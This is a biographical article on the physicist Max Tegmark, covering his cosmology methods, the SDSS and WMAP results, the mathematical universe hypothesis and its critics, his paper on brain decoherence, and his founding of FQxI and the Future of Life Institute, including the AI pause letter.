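# Max Tegmark: from cosmology to AI research and the Future of Life Institute

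## Education, academic posts and the measurement of the universe

Max Tegmark (born in Stockholm, 1967) is a Swedish-American physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years, then moved to research on artificial intelligence. He also co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds work on basic problems in physics, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. General readers mostly know him from two books, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) and *Life 3.0* (2017). His reputation among cosmologists rests on methods for extracting a few reliable numbers about the universe from very large and very noisy maps.

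### Stockholm and Berkeley

At school, Tegmark and a friend, Magnus Bodin, created and sold a word processor written in machine code for the ABC 80, a Swedish eight-bit computer. He also campaigned for nuclear disarmament as a volunteer for the Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society.

Tegmark started in economics, with a B.A. from the Stockholm School of Economics in 1989, followed by a physics degree from the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in 1990. MIT's online biography, *Max Tegmark*, lists the KTH degree as a B.Sc., while others list it as a master's in engineering physics. Both labels probably describe the same qualification. Swedish engineering students of that time worked toward a single long degree, the *civilingenjör*, without earning a separate bachelor's first. The degree has no exact English name, but it is closer in length to a master's.

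Tegmark left Sweden in 1990 for the University of California, Berkeley, where he earned an M.A. in 1992 and a Ph.D. in 1994. Joseph Silk supervised his thesis, "Probes of the Early Universe". While he was there, in 1992, the team behind NASA's COBE satellite announced that it had found variations in the cosmic microwave background (CMB), which gave cosmologists new data to debate.

The cosmic microwave background (CMB) is the oldest light in the universe. For about the first 380,000 years, the universe was so hot that light kept scattering off loose electrons. Once it cooled enough for atoms to form, the light could travel freely. That light now reaches us from every direction as faint microwaves, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Its temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000. These variations trace regions that were slightly more or less dense than average, and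 the denser ones later grew into galaxies.

Theories predict how strongly the temperature varies between patches of sky of a given size, but not whether a particular spot will be warm. Cosmologists therefore break the map into wave patterns, label each size of pattern with a number ℓ (features roughly 180/ℓ degrees across), and plot the average strength C_ℓ at each ℓ. This curve is the power spectrum. Its bumps and slopes depend on how much matter the universe contains, how fast it expands and several other quantities. An accurate curve lets cosmologists estimate these quantities, which justifies launching a satellite to measure it.

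### Munich and Princeton: compressing a map without losing anything

After Berkeley, Tegmark spent two years as a research associate at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich. He returned to the United States in 1996 as a Hubble Fellow and member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he published several papers in 1997 on a problem that would soon become urgent.

The textbook way to infer the properties of the universe from a map of the cosmic microwave background (CMB) is to try many combinations of values and compute how probable the observed map would be under each. For a map with n pixels, this requires an n-by-n table relating every pixel to every other, and the computing time grows as n³. Tegmark (1997), in *How to measure CMB power spectra without losing information*, reported that analysts had managed about 4,000 pixels this way and saw little hope of going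 much beyond 10,000. The next satellites, MAP (later renamed WMAP) and Planck, would deliver between one and ten million pixels, and analysing ten million this way would take about 15 billion times as much computing as analysing 4,000.

The obvious remedy is to shrink the data first. But how does anyone know that the shrinking has thrown nothing useful away?

Tegmark's answer used Fisher information, an idea from the statistics of the 1930s. Suppose the data have a probability f that depends on some unknown quantity λ. Take the logarithm of f, find how sharply it curves as λ changes, and average over the data sets that could have turned up:

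F = −⟨∂² ln f / ∂λ²⟩

If the curve has a sharp peak, a small change in λ makes the data much less probable, so λ can be measured precisely. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, no unbiased method can measure λ with an error bar smaller than 1/√F. With several unknowns, F becomes a matrix, and the limits come from its inverse.

A small case shows how this works. Take N independent measurements x₁ to x_N of something that averages zero and scatters around it in a bell curve with unknown variance C. Leaving out a constant,

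ln f = −(N/2) ln C − Σxᵢ²/(2C)

Differentiating twice with respect to C gives N/(2C²) − Σxᵢ²/C³. On average Σxᵢ² equals NC, so the second term averages N/C² and the total averages −N/(2C²). Flipping the sign gives F = N/(2C²). The smallest possible error on C is therefore C√(2/N), a relative error of √(2/N). This is 10% for N = 200, and halving it takes 800 measurements.

The simplest way to estimate C is to average the squares of the x's. The error of that average is also C√(2/N), exactly the minimum, so this one number can replace all 200 without losing any information about C. Averaging the x's themselves would give a number close to zero and leave C almost undetermined. Only the first method is what Tegmark called lossless, meaning that any set of cosmological parameters can be measured as accurately after the compression as before.

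*Karhunen-Loève Eigenvalue Problems in Cosmology*, by Tegmark, Taylor and Heavens, gives a formula for a full-sky CMB map that reduces to this example when the instrument has no noise. N is then 2ℓ + 1, the number of independent wave patterns on the sky at each ℓ. At ℓ = 100 there are 201 patterns, and the best possible error is again 10%. At ℓ = 2 there are five, and the best possible error is 63%. No better telescope can improve on this limit, which cosmologists call cosmic variance, because we have only one sky to look at.

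Real data are messier, and compressing them takes two steps. The COBE team first turned about 200 million readings, recorded in the order they were taken, into a map of 6,144 pixels. In *How to make maps from CMB data without losing information*, Tegmark compared ten ways of taking this first step by computing the Fisher information before and after. Averaging all the readings of each pixel loses information when the noise in one reading is related to the noise in the next, as happens when a detector drifts slowly. The COBE team was already weighting the readings by the inverse of their noise covariance, and Tegmark proved that this method was lossless. He also proved that a family of rival maps was equally good, since an analyst can convert any of them into any other without going back to the readings.

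The second step goes from the map to the power spectrum. Tegmark developed his own method for this, building on Andrew Hamilton's solution to the same problem for galaxy surveys. Hamilton's equations required a matrix with one row for every pair of pixels. For the COBE map, which has 3,881 pixels once the band of the Milky Way is cut out, that means about 7.5 million rows. Tegmark used algebra to reduce this to one row per pixel. His method multiplies the map by the inverse of its covariance matrix, which weakens the strong large-scale patterns that would otherwise leak into the measurement of the small ones, and softens the edges around the cut. It then squares and adds, much as in the example above. The resulting errors equal the Cramér-Rao limit, and the time needed for the main steps grows as the square of the number of pixels, rather than the cube as in older methods. Applied to the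 COBE map, the method produced 29 uncorrelated numbers.

The proof assumes that the fluctuations follow a bell curve, and for the lowest multipoles, up to about ℓ = 4, Tegmark advised keeping some extra numbers alongside the spectrum. The method also needs a guess at the power spectrum to set the weights. In *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference*, Pyne, Joachimi and colleagues (2026) list dependence on a good starting guess as a drawback of every compression method of this kind. They also call Tegmark's paper with Taylor and Heavens "seminal". MOPED, which Heavens and others published in 2000, applied that paper's ideas to the case where the average of the data, rather than their scatter, carries the information. In tests on a model survey resembling that of the European satellite Euclid, Pyne and colleagues found that MOPED, which needs no training, lost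 no information, while neural networks trained to minimize squared error kept at most 72% of the score used to measure information.

### Philadelphia: adding the galaxies

Fisher information also shows which quantities a data set cannot measure separately. If two quantities change the power spectrum in the same way, the matrix F has no inverse and the error bars on both become infinite. Tegmark and colleagues pointed out that several cosmological quantities come close to this when a CMB experiment measures only the broader features of the spectrum, so another kind of data is needed to separate them.

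The most promising kind was the galaxy redshift survey. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to us, making distant galaxies look redder, and the size of a galaxy's redshift gives its approximate distance. Measuring enough galaxies this way produces a three-dimensional map with its own power spectrum.

In 1998 *Cosmic Complementarity*, by Daniel Eisenstein (the lead author), Wayne Hu and Tegmark, proposed using a feature of galaxy maps as a ruler. Sound waves travelled through the hot gas of the early universe until the gas became transparent, leaving a slight excess of matter at one particular separation. That separation, now close to 500 million light-years, is still present in the distribution of galaxies, in a pattern called baryon acoustic oscillations. The CMB gives the ruler's true length. Comparing this with its apparent length in a galaxy map gives the distance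 to those galaxies, and with it the history of the universe's expansion. The idea has become one of the main reasons for building large redshift surveys.

By then Tegmark was moving to the University of Pennsylvania, which hired him as an assistant professor and gave him tenure in 2003. He continued his CMB work there. *How to measure CMB polarization power spectra without losing information* (Tegmark and de Oliveira-Costa, 2001) extended the 1997 method to the polarization of the radiation, where two types of pattern are hard to separate when an experiment covers only part of the sky. The best-known results of his Penn years came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), then the most ambitious redshift survey yet attempted.

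The measurements appeared in two papers in 2004. In *The Three-Dimensional Power Spectrum of Galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*, Tegmark, Blanton and colleagues measured the clustering of 205,443 galaxies over 2,417 square degrees of sky. Much of their effort went into dealing with subtle errors. For example, luminous galaxies cluster more strongly than dim ones, and at great distances a survey picks up only the luminous ones, so the largest scales in the map look more clumpy than they are. The team said nobody had corrected this kind of survey for that effect before.

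Tegmark, Strauss and colleagues then combined the galaxy spectrum, by now 19 data points, with the new CMB measurements from WMAP in *Cosmological parameters from SDSS and WMAP*. They needed the galaxy data because the simplest standard model has six adjustable quantities, and WMAP had in effect measured only five: the heights of the first three bumps in the CMB spectrum, their position, and the overall strength on large scales. This left a long, thin, curved region of combinations that all fit, which they called the "banana". The uncertainty grows if space is also allowed to be curved. The WMAP data alone could then fit a universe with no dark energy, provided it expanded at less than half the accepted rate.

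Adding the galaxies cut the banana short. The Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion, went from 74 (+18, −7) to 70 (+4, −3) kilometers per second per megaparsec, a megaparsec being 3.26 million light-years. The matter density, as a share of the total that makes space flat, went from 0.25 ± 0.10 to 0.30 ± 0.04. The upper limit on neutrino masses fell from 11 to 0.6 electronvolts, because heavy neutrinos would have smoothed out the small-scale clustering that the galaxies plainly show. (The 0.6 applies to each of the three kinds of neutrino. Later limits usually refer to the sum of all three, for which the 2004 figure is about 1.7.)

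It is fair to call Tegmark the leader of the analysis, but the survey was not his. He was first author of both papers, and the power spectrum measurement used a quadratic estimator of the type he had developed for the CMB. The SDSS collaboration was responsible for the telescope, the camera, the choice of galaxies and the thousands of spectra, and *Cosmological parameters from SDSS and WMAP* lists 67 names. The separate WMAP team supplied the CMB data and the software for evaluating them. SCAI's conference biography, *Max Tegmark* (2025), credits him with a share in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003, an award for the SDSS collaboration's work on galaxy clustering.

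Two later projects have remeasured all three quantities. The European satellite Planck mapped the CMB in much finer detail, and Aghanim, Akrami and colleagues (2018) published its final analysis in *Planck 2018 results. VI. Cosmological parameters*. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies as SDSS did. By April 2026 it had mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, according to AURA's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring* (2026). That is about 230 times the SDSS sample of 2004. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, Forero-Sánchez, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2026) worked out how well DESI can measure cosmological quantities without any CMB map, using only loose outside assumptions.

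| | WMAP alone | WMAP and SDSS (2004) | Planck (2018) | DESI without a CMB map (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble constant (km/s/Mpc) | 74 (+18, −7) | 70 (+4, −3) | 67.4 ± 0.5 | 68.8 ± 0.6 |
| Matter density | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.315 ± 0.007 | 0.304 ± 0.009 |
| Neutrino mass, 95% limit | 11 eV | 0.6 eV each | 0.12 eV for all three (with galaxy data) | 0.54 eV for all three |

The 2004 values have held up well. Planck's estimate of the expansion rate is lower and its estimate of the matter density is higher, both within the old error bars, and its errors are about six or seven times smaller. The limit on neutrino mass has changed more. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) combined DESI and CMB data in *DESI DR2 Results II* and lowered the upper limit on the combined mass of the three kinds of neutrino to 0.064 electronvolts, barely above the minimum of about 0.06 that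 laboratory experiments require.

The value of the Hubble constant and whether dark energy changes over time are still unsettled. Measurements of the Hubble constant from nearby supernovae tend to give about 73, which is hard to reconcile with Planck's value. Wong (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, used light bent around massive galaxies and got 71.1, but the 3.3% uncertainty is too large to settle the disagreement. The 2004 range of 67 to 74 includes all of these values. For dark energy, DESI's distances combined with CMB and supernova data favored a changing value by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernovae used, though later work has lowered the top figure. Forero-Sánchez and colleagues find only 1.4 without the other data. When they let dark energy vary, their Hubble constant drops to 64.5 ± 2.2 and their matter density rises to 0.351 ± 0.025, so the small error bars in the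 table depend on the simple model being correct. DESI will keep observing into 2028, partly for this reason, according to Fermilab's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring*.

Tegmark's other widely discussed result from Penn is harder to assess. In 2003 he, Angelica de Oliveira-Costa and Andrew Hamilton made their own version of the WMAP map, removing as much of our galaxy's microwave emission as they could. They found that the two broadest patterns in the map, ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 3, each have hot and cold spots lying roughly along a plane, and that the two planes align to within about ten degrees. In the standard theory, their directions should be unrelated. Other cosmologists later nicknamed the alignment the "axis of evil".

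Two lines drawn at random come within ten degrees of each other about once in 65 tries. That is unusual, but nobody had predicted this alignment, and people who search a map for anything strange will eventually find some one-in-65 oddity. The alignment also appears in the Planck data, so a fault in WMAP is unlikely to be the cause. Leftover radiation from our own galaxy is harder to rule out. Cosmic variance is greatest here, because the two patterns together amount to only twelve numbers, and measuring them again will not supply more. Chance seems the most likely explanation, though it may never be possible to prove it.

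### MIT and the radio sky

Tegmark moved to MIT in September 2004. His main new work in cosmology there was an attempt to map the long period between the CMB and the nearby galaxies, when hydrogen gas filled space and the first stars were starting to ionize it. Hydrogen emits radio waves 21 centimeters long, and the expansion of the universe has stretched those from that era to a couple of meters. In principle, they could be used to map far more of the universe in three dimensions than any galaxy survey can reach, but radio emission from our own galaxy is many thousands of times brighter.

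Detecting them takes a large collecting area, and so a large number of antennas. A conventional array compares the signals from every pair of antennas, and 1,000 antennas make almost 500,000 pairs. Tegmark and Matias Zaldarriaga proposed placing the antennas on a regular grid, so that a standard shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, can compare the signals in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than the number of antennas. Tegmark's MIT group built a small prototype. The work led to HERA, the Hydrogen Epoch of Reionization Array in South Africa, whose dishes are packed together in a regular pattern. Tegmark is one of many members of the HERA collaboration, and MIT lists HERA as the cosmology work he has continued since AI became his main subject.

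The American Physical Society elected him a Fellow in 2012. The citation lists his precision measurements from the CMB and galaxy clustering, his tests of theories of inflation and gravity, and his work on radio technology. It does not mention his idea that the universe is itself a mathematical structure, which was already making him famous outside the field.

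## The mathematical universe hypothesis and the Foundational Questions Institute

Most physicists would agree that mathematics describes the universe remarkably well. Tegmark goes further and holds that the universe is a mathematical structure. He sketched the idea in 1996, while working on the cosmic microwave background. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) turned it into an explicit argument, and he also wrote a short version for general readers, *Shut up and calculate* (2007).

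### From "described by" to "is"

The argument runs as follows:

1. There is an external physical reality completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of that reality must make sense to beings who share none of our concepts, such as aliens or future supercomputers. It cannot rely on words like "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls "baggage".
3. A description without baggage can contain only abstract entities and the relations between them. That is what a mathematical structure is.
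4. Therefore, external reality is a mathematical structure.

A small example shows what remains once the baggage is removed. Suppose two objects, 0 and 1, follow the rules 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0. Relabelling them "even" and "odd" gives the rules for adding even and odd numbers, such as odd plus odd makes even. The labels don't affect how the objects are related, so both tables define the same structure, which Tegmark encodes as 11220000110. A final theory of physics would be a structure of the same kind, but vastly larger.

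A mathematical structure like this never changes, yet things plainly happen. Tegmark answers that time is part of how the structure appears from inside. He contrasts the view of a frog living in the structure with that of a bird looking at all of it at once. Where the frog sees two particles orbiting each other, the bird sees two strands of spaghetti twisted into a double helix. The frog itself is a thick, tangled bundle of strands. Working out what the frog would experience from the equations alone is hard, and Tegmark claims only to have taken some first steps.

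Critics mostly attack the step from saying that mathematics describes reality to saying that reality is mathematics. Tegmark defends this step by pointing out that two structures are the same structure if their entities and relations match one to one, so a world that matches a mathematical structure is that structure. But this argument works only for things that have no features apart from their relations, and critics question whether the physical world is such a thing.

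The Cambridge philosopher Jeremy Butterfield presses this point in *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014). He accepts that there is an external reality, that it must have a description free of human concepts, and that the world *instantiates* a mathematical structure, but not that it is one. His own family instantiates the abstract property of having more than two members, but the family also has a mass and a temperature and is not itself that property. He thinks physical quantities have a nature beyond their place in the equations. If every positive charge became negative and vice versa, the laws of electromagnetism would work just as before and the relations would be the same, yet he thinks this would be a different state of affairs. If so, the relations leave out something about charge. Butterfield admits that the example makes his view plausible but does not prove it.

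Tegmark had answered this kind of objection in 2007, arguing that any properties beyond the structure would have no observable effects and that believing in them would make Karl Popper "turn in his grave". That is a reasonable reply about the swapped charges, since nobody living with them could tell the difference. However, it adds the premise that everything real makes an observable difference. The argument was supposed to need only an external reality, and one can believe in that without accepting this premise. The premise is also odd for Tegmark, who believes in many universes that nobody can observe.

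### Four kinds of multiverse

Suppose the universe is a mathematical structure. Why this one? The physicist John Wheeler used to ask why these particular equations and not others, and Tegmark's reply is that all mathematical structures exist, each as real as ours. This is the largest of the four multiverses in his scheme:

- Level I consists of regions of space too distant for their light to have reached us. The laws are the same there, but matter started out in different arrangements. If space is infinite, every arrangement turns up somewhere, and Tegmark puts an exact copy of you about 10^(10^29) meters away.
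- Level II consists of regions that took different forms after inflation, a brief burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Their constants, particles and even number of dimensions may differ from ours.
- Level III consists of the branches in Hugh Everett's "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, proposed in 1957. When a quantum event can go two ways, both happen, and observers in each branch see only one.
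- Level IV consists of the other mathematical structures, with different fundamental equations.

Level I has the best support. Hardly anyone doubts that space continues beyond what we can see, though the claim that it is infinite is an extrapolation. Level II relies on inflation, the standard account of the early universe, but as Butterfield notes, inflation would have happened at energies far beyond those at which anyone has tested the relevant physics. Level II usually also needs string theory, which may allow about 10^500 versions of the local laws and still lacks a rigorous formulation. Level III uses equations that physicists routinely test, but they disagree about whether the extra branches are real. No particular physical theory supports Level IV. Tegmark's main evidence for it is the success of mathematics in physics, which the physicist Eugene Wigner found mysterious.

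*Mathematics Is Physics* (2015) offers one alternative explanation for that success. People build mathematics from regularities they observe in the physical world, and then from regularities among those regularities, so even very abstract theories stay connected to it. On this account, it is hard to see how we could know anything about structures in other universes. Tegmark holds that mathematics exists independently of people and that they discover it, but this does not explain how they do so.

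### Which structures exist, and how to count observers

Tegmark argues that much of what people imagine does not exist at Level IV, because it is not a mathematical structure. He was replying to some critics who took him to mean that everything imaginable exists there and concluded that some universes must contain miracles. For example, without the connotations of its words, the sentence "God created Adam and Eve" describes only a set of three elements, none of them omnipotent, in which the first bears a certain relation to the other two.

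A more serious worry comes from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and explicit enough for a machine to check, leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Tegmark wondered whether a universe made of mathematics might be undefined in a similar way. He therefore proposed that the mathematical structure we live in, and perhaps every structure that exists, has only relations that a computer could work out in a finite number of steps. Whether a number is prime meets this condition, because a program can try every possible divisor and stop. For some other questions about whole numbers, no program is guaranteed to stop, so the proposal excludes structures that depend on them.

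The restriction might also help with the measure problem, which is that we cannot use a multiverse theory to predict what we should expect to see without some rule for weighting observers. If infinitely many observers see a blue sky and infinitely many see a green one, the probability of seeing blue is infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value, and the answer changes with the order of counting. Similarly, half of the whole numbers are even when counted in the usual order, but only a third are when counted as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on.

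Computable structures have finite descriptions, so Tegmark considered giving a description n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A universe that takes 10 bits to describe would then count 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20, which might explain why our laws are fairly simple. But he recognized that the length of a description depends on the code, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one code to another. He adds that the measure problem is not unique to Level IV, since inflation already faces it. That is true, but inflation also has successful predictions to support it.

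The restriction also conflicts with nearly every successful theory in physics, because these theories use real numbers, most of which take infinitely many digits to write down. Tegmark suggested replacing the real numbers with a smaller, computable set, or showing that continuous quantities are only approximations, but either would mean rebuilding much of physics.

### *Our Mathematical Universe* and its reviewers

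Knopf published *Our Mathematical Universe* in January 2014, bringing these ideas to a wide audience. The book opens with a bicycle accident in Stockholm that Tegmark survived, though he supposes that he died in some other universes. The first two parts cover cosmology and quantum physics, and the third presents the hypothesis. Reviewers generally praised the explanations of established physics but were skeptical of the rest. In *Nature*, the cosmologist Andrew Liddle called the book valuable but wrote that it carries its reader along like a cartoon character who has run off a cliff.

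The mathematician Edward Frenkel was harsher, complaining in *The New York Times* that Tegmark never fully explains what the hypothesis means and that parts of the book pass off "science fiction and mysticism" as science. The 2007 paper does define a mathematical structure precisely, down to the digits that encode it. If Frenkel was asking what turns a table of relations into a world someone could live in, Tegmark's answer in that paper is that nothing needs to, because a structure that contains self-aware parts will seem physically real to those parts.

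Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the trouble with the proposal is "not that it's wrong but that it's empty", and called it "radically untestable". Tegmark had argued in 2007 that parallel universes are predictions of theories, and that only some of a theory's predictions need to be testable. For example, physicists take general relativity's predictions about the inside of black holes seriously because the theory has passed other tests, even though nobody can look inside and report back.

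Another of Tegmark's tests of the mathematical universe is his prediction that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. But anyone who expects physics to keep succeeding predicts the same, whether the world is mathematics or is only described by it. He also says that proof of true randomness in the laws of physics would refute him. Yet by his own account, almost every observer in a many-worlds universe would see results that look perfectly random, so it is hard to imagine what such a proof would be. A further proposed test is to find a physical phenomenon that mathematics cannot describe. The cosmologist Andreas Albrecht, who liked the book, thought this test was meaningless. Woit's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, at least until someone solves the measure problem.

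### Quantum effects in the brain

Tegmark had numerical estimates to support his position in an earlier dispute, over whether consciousness depends on quantum computation. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that it does, and that the computation takes place in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Quantum computation requires superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, so the theory works only if they last long enough in the brain to affect thought.

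In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999, published in *Physical Review E* in 2000), Tegmark estimated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have all of these ions in two places at once, and a collision with any one of them would destroy the superposition. A single ion's superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so the neuron's would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink in the electric polarization traveling along the tube, and found that the nearest ion alone would destroy a superposition of two kink positions in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain's processes take roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. Tegmark concluded that the brain works as a classical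 system and that there was nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating it with ordinary neural networks.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about neurons but said he had attacked a microtubule model nobody held. In the Penrose-Hameroff theory, each protein is in a superposition of two shapes, which differ by shifts about the size of an atomic nucleus. That is about ten million times smaller than the 24 nanometers Tegmark had assumed, and in his formula a superposition lasts longer when the separation is smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules might extend it to between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds.

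Even the corrected time is too short without that shielding, because the theory requires superpositions that last from milliseconds up to a second. Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the reverse of what experimenters see. *Quantum Models of Mind* reports a mistake in the Hagan group's treatment of temperature. The physicist Henry Stapp, who had a different quantum theory of the mind, replied in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He explained that his theory relies on decoherence, so fast decoherence doesn't undermine it.

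### Founding FQXi

Few agencies would pay for research on questions like these. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who now also runs the Future of Life Institute, set up the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi, now styled FQxI) with Tegmark to fund it. In *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre (2006) wrote that national funders prefer fairly proven methods with a high probability of success, and shy away from work that looks speculative or "too philosophical". He did not blame them, since their approach pays for a lot of excellent science, but it leaves some interesting questions unfunded.

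Tegmark launched the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in October 2005 at a Berkeley symposium held by the John Templeton Foundation, the institute's first funder. Schwarzschild (2005), in *Foundational Questions Institute*, put the foundation's contribution at about $6 million over four years. The institute became a legal entity in February 2006, which probably explains why FQxI's *About Us* gives 2006 as the founding year.

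Templeton's funding caused some unease because the foundation promotes dialogue between science and religion. Aguirre answered that the foundation had no say over individual grants and required only that they fit the institute's charter. The physicist Sean Carroll, who had turned down Templeton money, called the first list of grantees "very good". The first round, in July 2006, gave $2.2 million to 30 physicists, according to Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006). Grants have since totaled more than $29 million, for work on subjects from the arrow of time to the nature of consciousness. The institute has also run conferences and essay contests.

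In FQxI's early years, Tegmark and Aguirre formed the "Scientific Directorate" that made the final decisions on grants. Biographies that still call Tegmark FQxI's scientific director are out of date. FQxI's *Our Team* page now lists David Sloan as chief scientific officer, Kavita Rajanna as chief operating officer and Aguirre as president of the board. It lists Tegmark only as a founder, with no seat on the board or the Scientific Advisory Council, which includes Butterfield.

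## Founding and leading the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, was Tegmark's second institute with Anthony Aguirre, after FQXi. Its work has covered nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but it has focused mostly on the prospects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at essentially all of them.

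### Why a cosmologist started it

Tegmark (2015) gave his reasons in *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay written when FLI was less than a year old. He wrote that people learned to make fire and later invented fire extinguishers and fire codes, and that such safety work matters more the more powerful a technology is. He wanted people to start this work for AI at once, and thought it "just plain stupid" to face the most important event in history without preparing.

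Tegmark believed such an event could happen because a brain is a collection of quarks and electrons arranged so that it computes, and no known law of physics prevents a better arrangement. A machine could also endanger people without hating them. He wrote that humans have nothing against ants but will flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

He also acted because he was tired of complaining. According to 80,000 Hours' web page for its 2022 podcast interview with him, he made a New Year's resolution on January 1, 2015 to stop complaining about things he wasn't trying to fix, and this led to FLI's first conference. The date must be wrong, since the conference opened the next day. He probably made the resolution a year earlier.

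Tegmark founded FLI in March 2014 with Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a statistics student who later joined the AI company DeepMind. They held a launch event at MIT that May, where the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel. The five founders still make up the board.

That spring Tegmark also wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* used a new Johnny Depp film as its starting point. They argued that machines able to improve their own design might quickly surpass people, and that the long-run question is whether anyone can control AI at all. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would reply that we'll leave the lights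 on. They named four nonprofits doing serious work on the problem, including FLI, which was then only weeks old. The article's biographical note did not mention that Tegmark had helped to found it.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

FLI began by hosting a conference in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015, for AI developers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. Galef (2015) wrote in *AI Conference* that the aim was to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. An open letter calling for such research followed. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

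Those signatures persuaded Elon Musk to give $10 million. The response from researchers surprised FLI. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants had requested about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals, and in July FLI chose 37 teams, about one applicant in eight. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the planned awards at about $7 million, including nearly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. FLI later gave a figure of $6.5 million in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

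Teams at Berkeley and Oxford studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI, worked on systems that detect situations their designers had not anticipated. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on getting AI to explain its decisions. Other grants funded research on economics and autonomous weapons, and a policy center shared by Oxford and Cambridge. Tegmark told Malay Mail (2015) that all previous investment had gone into making systems more intelligent. The grants were small by industry standards, but they let academics work on AI safety openly, with peer review, when many of their colleagues considered it science fiction.

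The conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 took the same approach further. Participants spent five days on a list of principles for AI, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The final 23 principles included a request that developers cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. More than 5,000 people signed the list, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and California's legislature endorsed it in 2018. But the principles were not binding, and DeepMind and OpenAI, which both had people at Asilomar, were soon competing in the way the principles warned against.

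### *Life 3.0*

*Life 3.0* (2017) brought the argument to general readers. Tegmark divides life into stages by how much of itself it can redesign. Bacteria, or Life 1.0, get both their bodies and their behavior from evolution. Humans, or Life 2.0, are mostly stuck with their bodies but can learn languages and professions. Life 3.0 could redesign both, and AI might be the first example. He argues that intelligence depends on how matter processes information, not on what the matter is, so machines could overtake us. A very capable machine would be dangerous if its goals differed from ours. People learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave no second chance, so the safety work has to come first. Because physics does not determine the outcome, Tegmark describes about a dozen possible futures and asks readers which they want. In an interview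 for Science Friday's *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years?*, he said the useful question was what people can do today to make the outcome as good as possible.

The book made him a public figure in the AI debate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences gave him a gold medal in 2019, citing his work on the cosmos and on the opportunities and risks of AI.

### From conferences to campaigns

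FLI now wants to prohibit some AI development, but its early supporters mostly wanted to make AI safer without slowing it down. A paragraph still on the institute's staff page, apparently from those years, says the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to speed up safety research.

The Future of Life Institute gained campaigning experience through its work on weapons. In 2017 it gathered 3,700 scientists in support of the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, and released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small drones that pick out and kill people. According to the institute's *Our history*, the film has had more than 100 million views. The institute also lobbied on the European Union's AI Act and successfully pressed for rules covering general-purpose models. Tegmark testified to the European Parliament on this in March 2022.

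A year later FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be verifiable and called on governments to impose it if the labs refused. About 1,100 people had signed when the first news reports appeared, and the total later passed 30,000. Musk signed but predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, which they did. He launched his own AI company the same year.

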